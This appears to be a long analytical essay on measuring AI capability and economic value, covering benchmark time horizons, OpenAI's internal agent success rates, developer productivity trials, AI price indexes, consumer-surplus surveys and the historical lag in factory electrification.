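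Witkin also objects that models may have seen some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 families of related tasks that METR took from HCAST, its main collection of software tasks. Eleven of those 35 had solutions on the public internet, and another ten had tasks that were public. A model that remembers a published solution gets credit for a skill it may lack when it works on a company's private code.

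Even a pass achieved without cheating may not be worth much to an employer. According to a note METR published in March 2026, the people who run a software project would not accept many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench. They also care whether the code is easy to read, fits the rest of the project and avoids problems that the tests don't cover.

Automatic checks make a model more reliable as well as easier to score. In a job of ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes the job only 11 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes it 82 per cent of the time. If a test catches every mistake and lets the 80 per cent model retry a failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 96 per cent, and it finishes the job 66 per cent of the time. This assumes that the second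 attempt is independent of the first. Models tend to fail the same task repeatedly, so the real gain would be smaller. Programmers often have such tests, but someone writing a business plan may not learn about a mistake for a year.

### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

AI companies can observe how well their models do real work because their own researchers use them all day. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the research tasks its staff give to coding agents. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it.

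| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates for October differ widely by kind of work, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
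| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from differences in task length, since answering a question probably takes less time than building a test environment. Still, a researcher who mostly watches training runs gets much more from the same agent than a colleague who writes the code that serves models to users, so their average gain would be a poor estimate for either.

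Tasks counted as successes may also have needed human help. In similar data that OpenAI published in September, a person had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Those charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If, for example, 40 tasks succeed, 47 fail and 13 are unclear, the success rate without the unclear tasks is 46 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 53 per cent.

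OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which could hide real progress. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 50 per cent. A better model succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones, so researchers trust it more and give it four hard tasks for every easy one. Its overall rate is still 50 per cent. The success rate could also overstate progress, if researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them.

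Whether a 46 per cent success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose that a task would take a researcher T hours, that describing it to an agent and checking the answer takes c hours, and that the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating the task saves on average

pT − c

hours. For a three-hour task, this gives:

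| Success rate | Saving if c is 30 minutes | Saving if c is 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 11 minutes | −19 minutes |
| 46% | 53 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 12 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes |

When the success rate doubles from 23 to 46 per cent, the saving grows almost fivefold in the middle column and changes from a loss to a gain in the last column. Usefulness can therefore grow faster than the score, at least around the point where delegating becomes worthwhile.

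The formula assumes that the researcher notices every failure. If the researcher misses a mistake in one of every 20 delegated tasks, and each missed mistake later wastes 20 hours of work, the average loss is an hour per task, which is more than the 53-minute saving.

### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts such data into time horizons and compares them with what the benchmarks imply. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He then converts ECI scores into 80 per cent horizons, with the horizon doubling every five points, and gets roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. These are 33 and 41 times as long as his first estimates.

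Naam's figure for OpenAI is already higher than the company's own, because Naam raises the success rates to allow for failures that the model didn't cause. These happen when researchers give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, or when the agent's tools break down.

Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in how well the people being timed know the code. METR times people who are new to a project. When it tried some tasks from its own code, its engineers, who knew that code, were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders it had hired, according to Witkin. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on people who know its code, this difference alone could shrink the gap from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten, which leaves a gap of about threefold.

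The benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation. The longest 80 per cent horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

Whatever its cause, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If time horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they will stay about 18 months behind the benchmarks, which delays the forecasts without changing the shape of the curve. But if real-work horizons double only once a year, the gap grows fivefold every year. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80 per cent horizon would reach a 40-hour working week around the end of 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in early 2034 if it doubled every year.

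Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew slowly from June to October. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show whether the gap is widening.

We can check the claim roughly by applying METR's formula to OpenAI's figures for March and October. If we place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, they are exactly one doubling apart, and we can calculate the slope β and the time horizons for each month:

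| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's pace, both horizons would have grown 3.8-fold in those seven months. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's trend but still fast. The 80 per cent horizon hardly changed, which fits Naam's claim.

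The two rows differ because agents improved more on the long tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the slope. METR's reply to Marcus, that requiring a higher success rate only delays the trend, holds only if the slope stays constant. If the slope keeps flattening on real work, the reply is wrong for that work, and Marcus is right that reliability is improving more slowly than the headline numbers.

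However, an 80 per cent horizon calculated this way is very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because calculating it means extending the line to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32 per cent instead of 35, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50 per cent horizon would have risen by only eight minutes.

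Faulty requests also distort the 80 per cent horizon more than the 50 per cent horizon. If one request in ten is impossible as stated, an agent must succeed on 89 per cent of the possible ones to reach 80 per cent overall. With a slope of 0.6, that cuts the measured 80 per cent horizon by more than half and the 50 per cent horizon by about a quarter. As models improve, impossible requests make up a growing share of their failures, so the 80 per cent horizon can stall even while the models get better. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but it requires a guess about how many requests are faulty.

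There is therefore good evidence that agents perform worse on real work than their benchmark scores imply, and an extrapolation from the ECI isn't enough reason to expect an agent to handle nine-hour research tasks reliably. The evidence that performance on real work is also improving more slowly is weaker. It covers only a few months at one company. OpenAI changed its method of measurement during that time, and staff may have begun to delegate harder tasks.

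### Tasks that need judgement

Research tasks that need judgement are the hardest to score. For example, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

METR added tasks of this kind in its November update, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

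The models did improve at designing tests. A year earlier METR had judged earlier models' work "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. The models may have made real progress that has not yet produced anything of value. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

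*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures research judgement more directly. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. The right answer is the one that experienced researchers preferred. To make these answers reliable, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements before settling on scores, and kept only judgements in which they had strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

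Human researchers agree with these answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, though the gap between it and the human researchers is clearer. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if it matches the experts' answer, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points when it disagreed with them.

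OpenAI's staff see the same weakness, according to iXBT. They think AI is still worse than they are at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Researchers in safety and post-training (the stages after pretraining) credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In pretraining, some said they had worked out ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another pretraining researcher still trusted his own judgement more than AI's, but was not at all sure this would last.

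If models stay bad at choosing what to work on, faster execution will mostly help people who already have good project ideas, because finishing a poorly chosen project sooner doesn't make it more useful.

### Do programmers finish their work sooner?

A randomised trial can measure how much time AI saves on real work, instead of estimating it from success rates. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

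The AI tools slowed the developers down by 19 per cent, a figure repeated in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. They knew their code very well, so they lost time explaining tasks to the AI that they could have done quickly themselves. In the formula above, T was small and c was large.

The result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a follow-up study whose data suggest that newer models do speed up developers materially. But METR no longer considers the method reliable, because developers had become too attached to AI to accept the trial's terms. Some declined to join, and others left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

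A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, AI saves 25 per cent of the total time. If the developer keeps four of those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to about 8 per cent. METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

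Many developers had also started to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task a misleading measure. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand, and a developer who supervises three agents in parallel needs two hours to finish three such tasks. Each task takes longer than it would by hand, but the developer would have finished only one and a third tasks in those two hours without the agents.

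This way of working is now normal at OpenAI. By mid-October more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Agent use per researcher had grown from half an eight-hour working day to 5.7 such days, every day. (An agent can work around the clock, and several can work at once.)

### More code, but few more releases

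A programmer who finishes tasks faster doesn't necessarily produce more software that people use. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are packages of changes that a colleague reviews before they enter the main version of the code. In a study by He and co-authors, pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, measured both coding activity and releases, the finished versions that go out to users. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent.

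The simplest explanation is that writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If coding takes up a share f of that work and AI makes it s times as fast, the total time falls to

1 − f + f/s

of what it was. An increase of 180 per cent makes s equal to 2.8. For releases to rise by 30 per cent, the total time must fall to 1/1.3, or 77 per cent. This requires f to be about 0.36, so coding would have been a little over a third of the work. In that case even infinitely fast coding could raise the number of releases by only 56 per cent, unless the other two-thirds also speeds up.

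That calculation counts all the extra activity, but some of it may not have saved any time. AI can write ten lines where five would do, and programmers may try several versions of a feature and discard most of them. They may also put more into each release instead of releasing more often, and a count of releases would not include that useful work. The 30 per cent therefore doesn't directly measure how much more useful the programmers became, but it comes closer than the 180 per cent.

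Code review is a likely bottleneck. A team that gets 20 pull requests a week and spends half an hour reviewing each one needs ten hours for review. If it gets 2.09 times as many, it needs about 21 hours. The team can take the extra hours from other work, let the requests pile up, or check each one less carefully and let more mistakes through. Benchmark scores don't reflect any of these effects, because checking a benchmark's answers takes almost no effort.

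A team can also give some of the review to AI. But according to OpenAI's staff, agents are still worse than people at some things, including judging the quality of code. An AI reviewer may also miss the AI programmer's mistakes if both are versions of the same model.

Computing power also limits research, because researchers have to test ideas on computers that others want to use too. The Rundown AI reports that in August OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than in any month since January 2025. But OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

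OpenAI's figures suggest that much of the agents' work does not lead to better models. Researchers' use of agents grew 11-fold, but iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI's trend for the best models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two rates come from different periods and different versions of the index, so even this small difference is uncertain. It may also be too early to see the effect of the agents' work, since a model released in the autumn depends on research from months before.

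OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was up to 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing power. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. That is a large gain for a tool that hardly anyone had two years earlier, but it is far less than elevenfold. The estimate also relies on opinions about a hypothetical trade, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

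Releasing more software also doesn't mean that people will use more of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no matching rise in downloads. Users have limited time to try new programs, and a programmer who can build an app in a day instead of a month still has to find out what users want.

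## How can the value of AI be measured in money?

Lines of code, releases and downloads don't show how much people gain from AI. Money is a common unit, but we could count several sums. Suppose a shopkeeper would pay up to $30 to have a contract translated. An AI service does it for $2 and spends $1.50 on computing. A year later, a new model translates just as well for 20 cents.

| Measure | In the example | What it misses |
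|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2 | The other $28 of value to the shopkeeper, and all free use |
| Price of a fixed level of performance | Falls tenfold in a year | How many people want that performance, and what it is worth to them |
| Consumer surplus (the most a user would pay, minus what they do pay) | $28 | Gains to companies, and effects on other people |
| Profit | 50 cents | Gains that competition passes on to customers |

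When the price drops to 20 cents, revenue from the shopkeeper falls by 90 per cent and the consumer surplus rises to $29.80. AI companies' revenue can therefore fall while their customers become better off.

### Revenue

News reports usually give an AI company's annualised revenue, which is typically the latest month's revenue times twelve. A fast-growing company has not yet earned that much in any year.

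Sherwood News, citing OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. The latest figures are unconfirmed. Axios reported on 29 September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, while The Business Times had reported just over six weeks earlier that it had passed $40 billion. Growth of up to 75 per cent in about six weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not be measures of the same thing. Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

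Even a correct figure can mislead when extrapolated. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, which is about 80-fold growth a year. The post warns against projecting that rate forward, since it would take revenue to $800 billion within the year. Those numbers imply that revenue started at about $10 billion. If it had kept tripling every quarter, it would have reached $130 billion by the end of July, twice the figure Reuters reported.

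Revenue measures what customers actually paid, but that can differ greatly from what they gained. A company that spends $1,000 on AI agents to save $1,100 of staff time adds $1,000 to AI revenue but gains only $100. Someone who would pay $500 for a chatbot but gets it free gains $500 of value and adds nothing to revenue. Revenue also doesn't show how much more AI service people get for their money, since that depends on how prices changed.

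### Pricing light instead of lamps

Economists faced the same problem with lighting. Suppose a lamp costs $1 and gives 1,000 lumen-hours of light over its life (a lumen-hour is one lumen, a unit of visible light, for one hour). A newer lamp costs $2 and gives 10,000 lumen-hours, so the price of light has fallen by 80% even though the price of a lamp has doubled.

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the efficiency of lighting back to Babylonian times and compared the true price of light with a conventional price index. The conventional index had overstated the growth in price since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600, an error of less than 4 per cent a year compounded over almost two centuries. Nordhaus also priced light in hours of work, a measure that can include people who had no money. Our World in Data's *Hours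 of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) reproduces that series from 100,000 BCE to 1992.

A computer has no single output, as a lamp has light, so economists price its characteristics. A hedonic price index uses a statistical model to estimate how much more buyers pay for features such as a faster clock or more memory, then calculates how the price of a machine with fixed features changes. A matched-model index is simpler and tracks each product's price from month to month. If a new computer is twice as fast as last year's and sells for the same price, the matched-model index shows no change, while the hedonic index shows a fall.

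The choice affects official statistics. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites research finding that the official matched-model index for microprocessors missed part of the fall in their price because chip makers had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models for software in its consumer price index.

### What is the lumen-hour of AI?

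AI developers usually charge by the token when other programs use their models. But one model's tokens may be worth far more than another's, so researchers fix a level of performance and find the price of reaching it. For example, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

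The price per token can mislead, because reasoning models write far more tokens for each answer. If the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens but an answer takes 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the price of an answer doubles from one cent to two.

The price of answering a benchmark question at a given accuracy, or of completing a given task, avoids this problem. Both measures are closer to the price of a lumen-hour, but neither is as good. An electric bulb can replace a candle for almost any purpose, but a model that matches GPT-4 on science questions may be worse than GPT-4 at answering a customer's complaint. Developers can also tune a cheap model to a well-known benchmark, which makes the price of a given score fall faster than the price of useful work. An hour of skilled human work is not clearly a better unit, because the time a task takes people predicts AI's success well only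 in some fields.

### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Epoch AI originally measured the price per token. For each of six benchmarks, it picked a past model's score, listed the successively cheaper models that reached that score, and fitted an exponential to their prices. The fitted price fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and benchmark. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it fell 40-fold a year. The raw prices for that score fell more slowly, from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year.

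The highest rates come from short periods. The cost of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same benchmark fell from $6 in June 2024 to 18 cents in less than eight months. That is a 33-fold fall, equivalent to 260-fold per year. Epoch AI itself doubted that the fastest falls would last.

Its newer study, summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), counts the whole cost of an answer, including the extra tokens. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold each year, halving about every 3.2 months. Roodman and Bye say this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computation, which halved about every 19 months, and 54 times as fast as the fall in the price of electricity, which halved about every 15 years.

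The comparison of AI with computation and electricity is rough. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computation data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973, while the AI prices before 2023 are extrapolations. A kilowatt-hour is also the same product whoever sells it, whereas two AI models with the same benchmark score are not the same product.

The yearly rate also depends on how new the capability is. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fall by about 66 per cent a quarter when a score is first state of the art and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Those rates amount to falls of about 75-fold and fivefold a year. Epoch AI's researchers suggest that developers can charge extra for a capability while it is scarce, until competition and better engineering bring the price down. Part of the fall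 in price may therefore come from shrinking profit margins rather than a fall in developers' costs.

*The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running models at a given level of benchmark performance falls more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate can differ greatly even between two tests of the same subject. In a study the paper cites, the cost of solving a mathematics problem fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH-500 benchmark but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

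Zhu's estimate is much lower again. Zhu built a hedonic index of all the models on sale, rather than following the cheapest one, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 to 59 per cent. A matched-model index fell by only 7 per cent a year. The average list price rose slightly, so the entire decline came from new, better models priced close to the models they surpassed. Two months of new releases account for half of the decline, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026.

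Zhu's result also depends on the spacing of the capability scale, and Lewis argued that nobody knows the true spacing. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models may have seen the answers in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated rate of decline by a third to a half or more, depending on the statistical method. Across Zhu's main variants, the estimated decline ranges from 29 to 59 per cent a year.

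For the price of a *completed task*, Zhu can't establish any trend:

| Months covered | Method | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | One regression for all months | +36% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Rolling seven-month windows | +120% |
| March to July 2026 | Rolling thirteen-month windows | −38% |

All three are consistent with no change. The main weakness is that Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the paper.

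Epoch AI's price is roughly what a customer pays by always switching to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index describes the whole market. This difference can't explain the entire gap, because even the lowest listed price among the more capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on Zhu's capability threshold. The studies also cover different periods, and Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record-low prices, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

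Customers who always want the best model may not see prices fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the prices of the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years, but that the prices of flagship models do not decline exponentially. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

The disagreement matters because we need a price index to turn revenue into a volume of service. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If prices fall by half while revenue stays the same, customers are getting twice as much, so we multiply the growth in revenue by the fall in price:

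| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Implied growth in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 1.07-fold | 5-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 24- to 47-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 61-fold |

This calculation is rough because the indexes cover different months and none includes subscriptions. But it shows that we can't say how fast AI services are growing, even to within a factor of ten, without choosing a unit of performance.

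### What would users want in return for giving it up?

Neither revenue nor prices show what AI is worth to the people who use it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by surveying American adults who use AI chatbots, 1,491 of them in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

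They then fitted a curve to the answers,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β·ln x

where P is the probability that someone accepts an offer of x dollars, and α and β are constants. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of people who refuse, from zero to $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve months gives the total:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
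|---|---|---|
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean value per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Because people in the survey already have the tools, it asks how much money they would accept to give up access, rather than how much they would pay for it. The amount they name doesn't include their subscription fee, since they would save that money without access.

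The mean is about eleven times the median, so a minority of users account for most of the total. Collis has presented the answers behind a similar estimate for 2024, when the mean was also $98:

| Offer | Share who would keep AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

If we join these points with straight lines, the area underneath gives an estimated value of $98. About half of that value lies between $150 and $400, so it comes from the answers of the roughly one quarter of users who would refuse $150. By contrast, 44 per cent of users would give up AI for a month for $1.

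The totals could be too high, because nobody in the 2025 and 2026 surveys actually had to give anything up, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would really accept. They could also be too low, because 12 per cent of those offered $500 in March 2026 turned it down, yet the calculation assumes AI is worth no more than $500 to them. The change between the surveys is more reliable than either total if the bias stayed about the same.

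Consumer surplus also leaves out effects on other people. An applicant may want $200 to give up AI because the other applicants use it to polish their letters. If they all gave it up, they might lose little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their estimate also excludes harms such as addiction and lost expertise, and possible benefits such as faster scientific discovery.

### Why free use escapes the accounts

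Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods and services at the price people pay for them, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing directly, however useful it is. If someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying a translator $50, GDP falls by $50 unless they spend the money on something else. Very cheap AI has a similar effect. When a better model costs the same as the old one, a matched-model price index records no change in price, so the statistics miss the extra output.

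Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that American users gained about $97 billion from AI in 2024, while the main AI companies earned only about $7 billion in the United States. By this count, users received about 93 per cent of the total. That share is probably lower now, because the reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic alone exceed $100 billion a year, though this includes revenue from business customers and other countries.

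### Why revenue can outrun the benefit per user

From August 2025 to February 2026, the leading 50 per cent time horizon grew 3.4-fold. Between surveys in July 2025 and March 2026, the mean value per user rose by only 27 per cent. The median value more than tripled, but from a very low level.

Most people in the survey used AI to look things up, get practical advice or write. A model that can finish a 12-hour programming task may be no better than its predecessor at answering a question about a recipe.

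Revenue can keep growing exponentially because more people subscribe, free users start to pay, and companies run more agents for longer. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimated consumer surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, only 6 per cent more than in March. The growth came from new users, since the value per user fell slightly. Anthropic's revenue grew about 6.5-fold over the first seven months of 2026, if the reported figures are right.

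Anthropic's customers may still have gained from the extra spending. The survey measures what individuals say AI is worth to them, and employees wouldn't include the money that a coding agent saves their employer. To see those gains, we have to look at companies' own accounts.

### Profits

Unlike revenue, a company's profit accounts for the cost of providing its service. But an AI developer's profit is a poor guide to the value of its current models, because it also accounts for the cost of building the next model. Suppose a developer receives $10 billion in revenue from a model that costs $4 billion to run, and spends $12 billion on training its successor. It loses $6 billion, although customers pay two and a half times what it costs to serve them.

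Competition also keeps profits well below the benefit to society. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a later study by Nordhaus, which found that innovators kept only about 3 per cent of the total gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. AI developers may find it especially hard to keep more, as Tom's Hardware points out, because a rival can soon offer the same performance at a much lower price.

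The profits of companies that *use* AI are a better test of whether it saves them money. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on their earnings before interest and tax, the same share as before. Meanwhile, among companies with over a billion dollars in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent in a year.

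The flat 37 per cent is a reason not to treat AI spending as proof of a return, but it can hide real gains. Companies are asked only whether AI had any effect, so one whose savings grew from $1 million to $50 million counts the same in both years. New projects also cost money before they pay off. And if every company in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by a tenth and competition forces prices down by the same amount, customers get the whole benefit and no company's earnings rise. If companies are passing on their savings in this way, prices in the industries that use AI most should fall relative to other prices.

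## Does the adoption of AI follow the curve of electricity?

Companies may see little profit from AI because they have not yet reorganised their work around it. Factories had the same problem with electricity. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but productivity in American factories surged only in the 1920s. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used that delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and people now make the same argument about AI.

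### How electricity reached factories and homes

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the capacity of all the engines and motors that drove factory machines, along with an index of output per hour worked. From these we can calculate electricity's share of factory power and the growth of productivity after each date:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Yearly growth in output per hour until the next date |
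|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.1% |
| 1919 | 53% | 5.6% |
| 1929 | 78% | 2.0% (to 1937) |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and 25 points in the next decade. Yet output per hour grew about five times as fast in the second decade as in the first, so factories evidently gained little just from having electric motors.

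Homes took about as long to electrify as factories did. According to *Historical Statistics of the United States*, a census compilation, about 8 per cent of American homes had electricity in 1907, 35 per cent in 1920 and 68 per cent in 1930. The country generated about 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 115 billion in 1930, so generation doubled every six and a half years on average.

Electricity also became cheaper, though slowly at first. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that its real price fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902. It then fell by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. (The price of light fell faster, since lamps were improving too.)

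### From one motor to a rebuilt factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the engineering journals of the time to explain what changed inside the factories. In a typical steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

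At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors. Managers could stop one group of machines while the others kept running, and they could put a workshop in a separate wing, where it would have been hard to extend a shaft from the main building. Factories that made this change typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But that saved little money, because energy was usually only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product.

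The larger gains came with unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor and eliminates the shafts. Owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time moving materials. Overhead cranes could lift heavy parts through the space that belts had filled. Roofs no longer had to carry the weight of the shafts, so new buildings could be lighter and cheaper. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

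Raising output mattered much more than saving coal. Suppose, for example, that energy makes up 2 per cent of a factory's costs, materials 50 per cent, and wages, machines and buildings the other 48 per cent. Using a quarter less energy cuts total costs by 0.5 per cent. Making 25 per cent more goods with the same workers, machines and buildings cuts the cost of each item by 9.6 per cent, almost 20 times as much.

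Unit drive still took decades to spread. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand rather than the average demand of a group. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines for built-in motors. Few owners wanted to scrap working equipment, so unit drive was easiest to introduce in new factories.

Factory owners also needed to learn how to use electricity. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and installed them free of charge, because a factory that installed motors without planning might gain nothing. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine still used an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

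### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

David was trying to explain what economists call the Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital can't explain, grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989.

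David estimated that computers were about as widespread in the American economy of the late 1980s as electric power had been in factories around 1900. If so, people were expecting results too early. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, which is some support for his view. But he had not used the history of electricity to predict this, and he warned that it did not guarantee a surge.

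A useful technology can even make productivity look worse at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Suppose a company's 100 employees make $10 million worth of goods a year. The company then takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because the statistics don't count a better way of working as output. If the redesign succeeds and the same 100 people make $12 million worth of goods the next year, measured productivity rises by a third.

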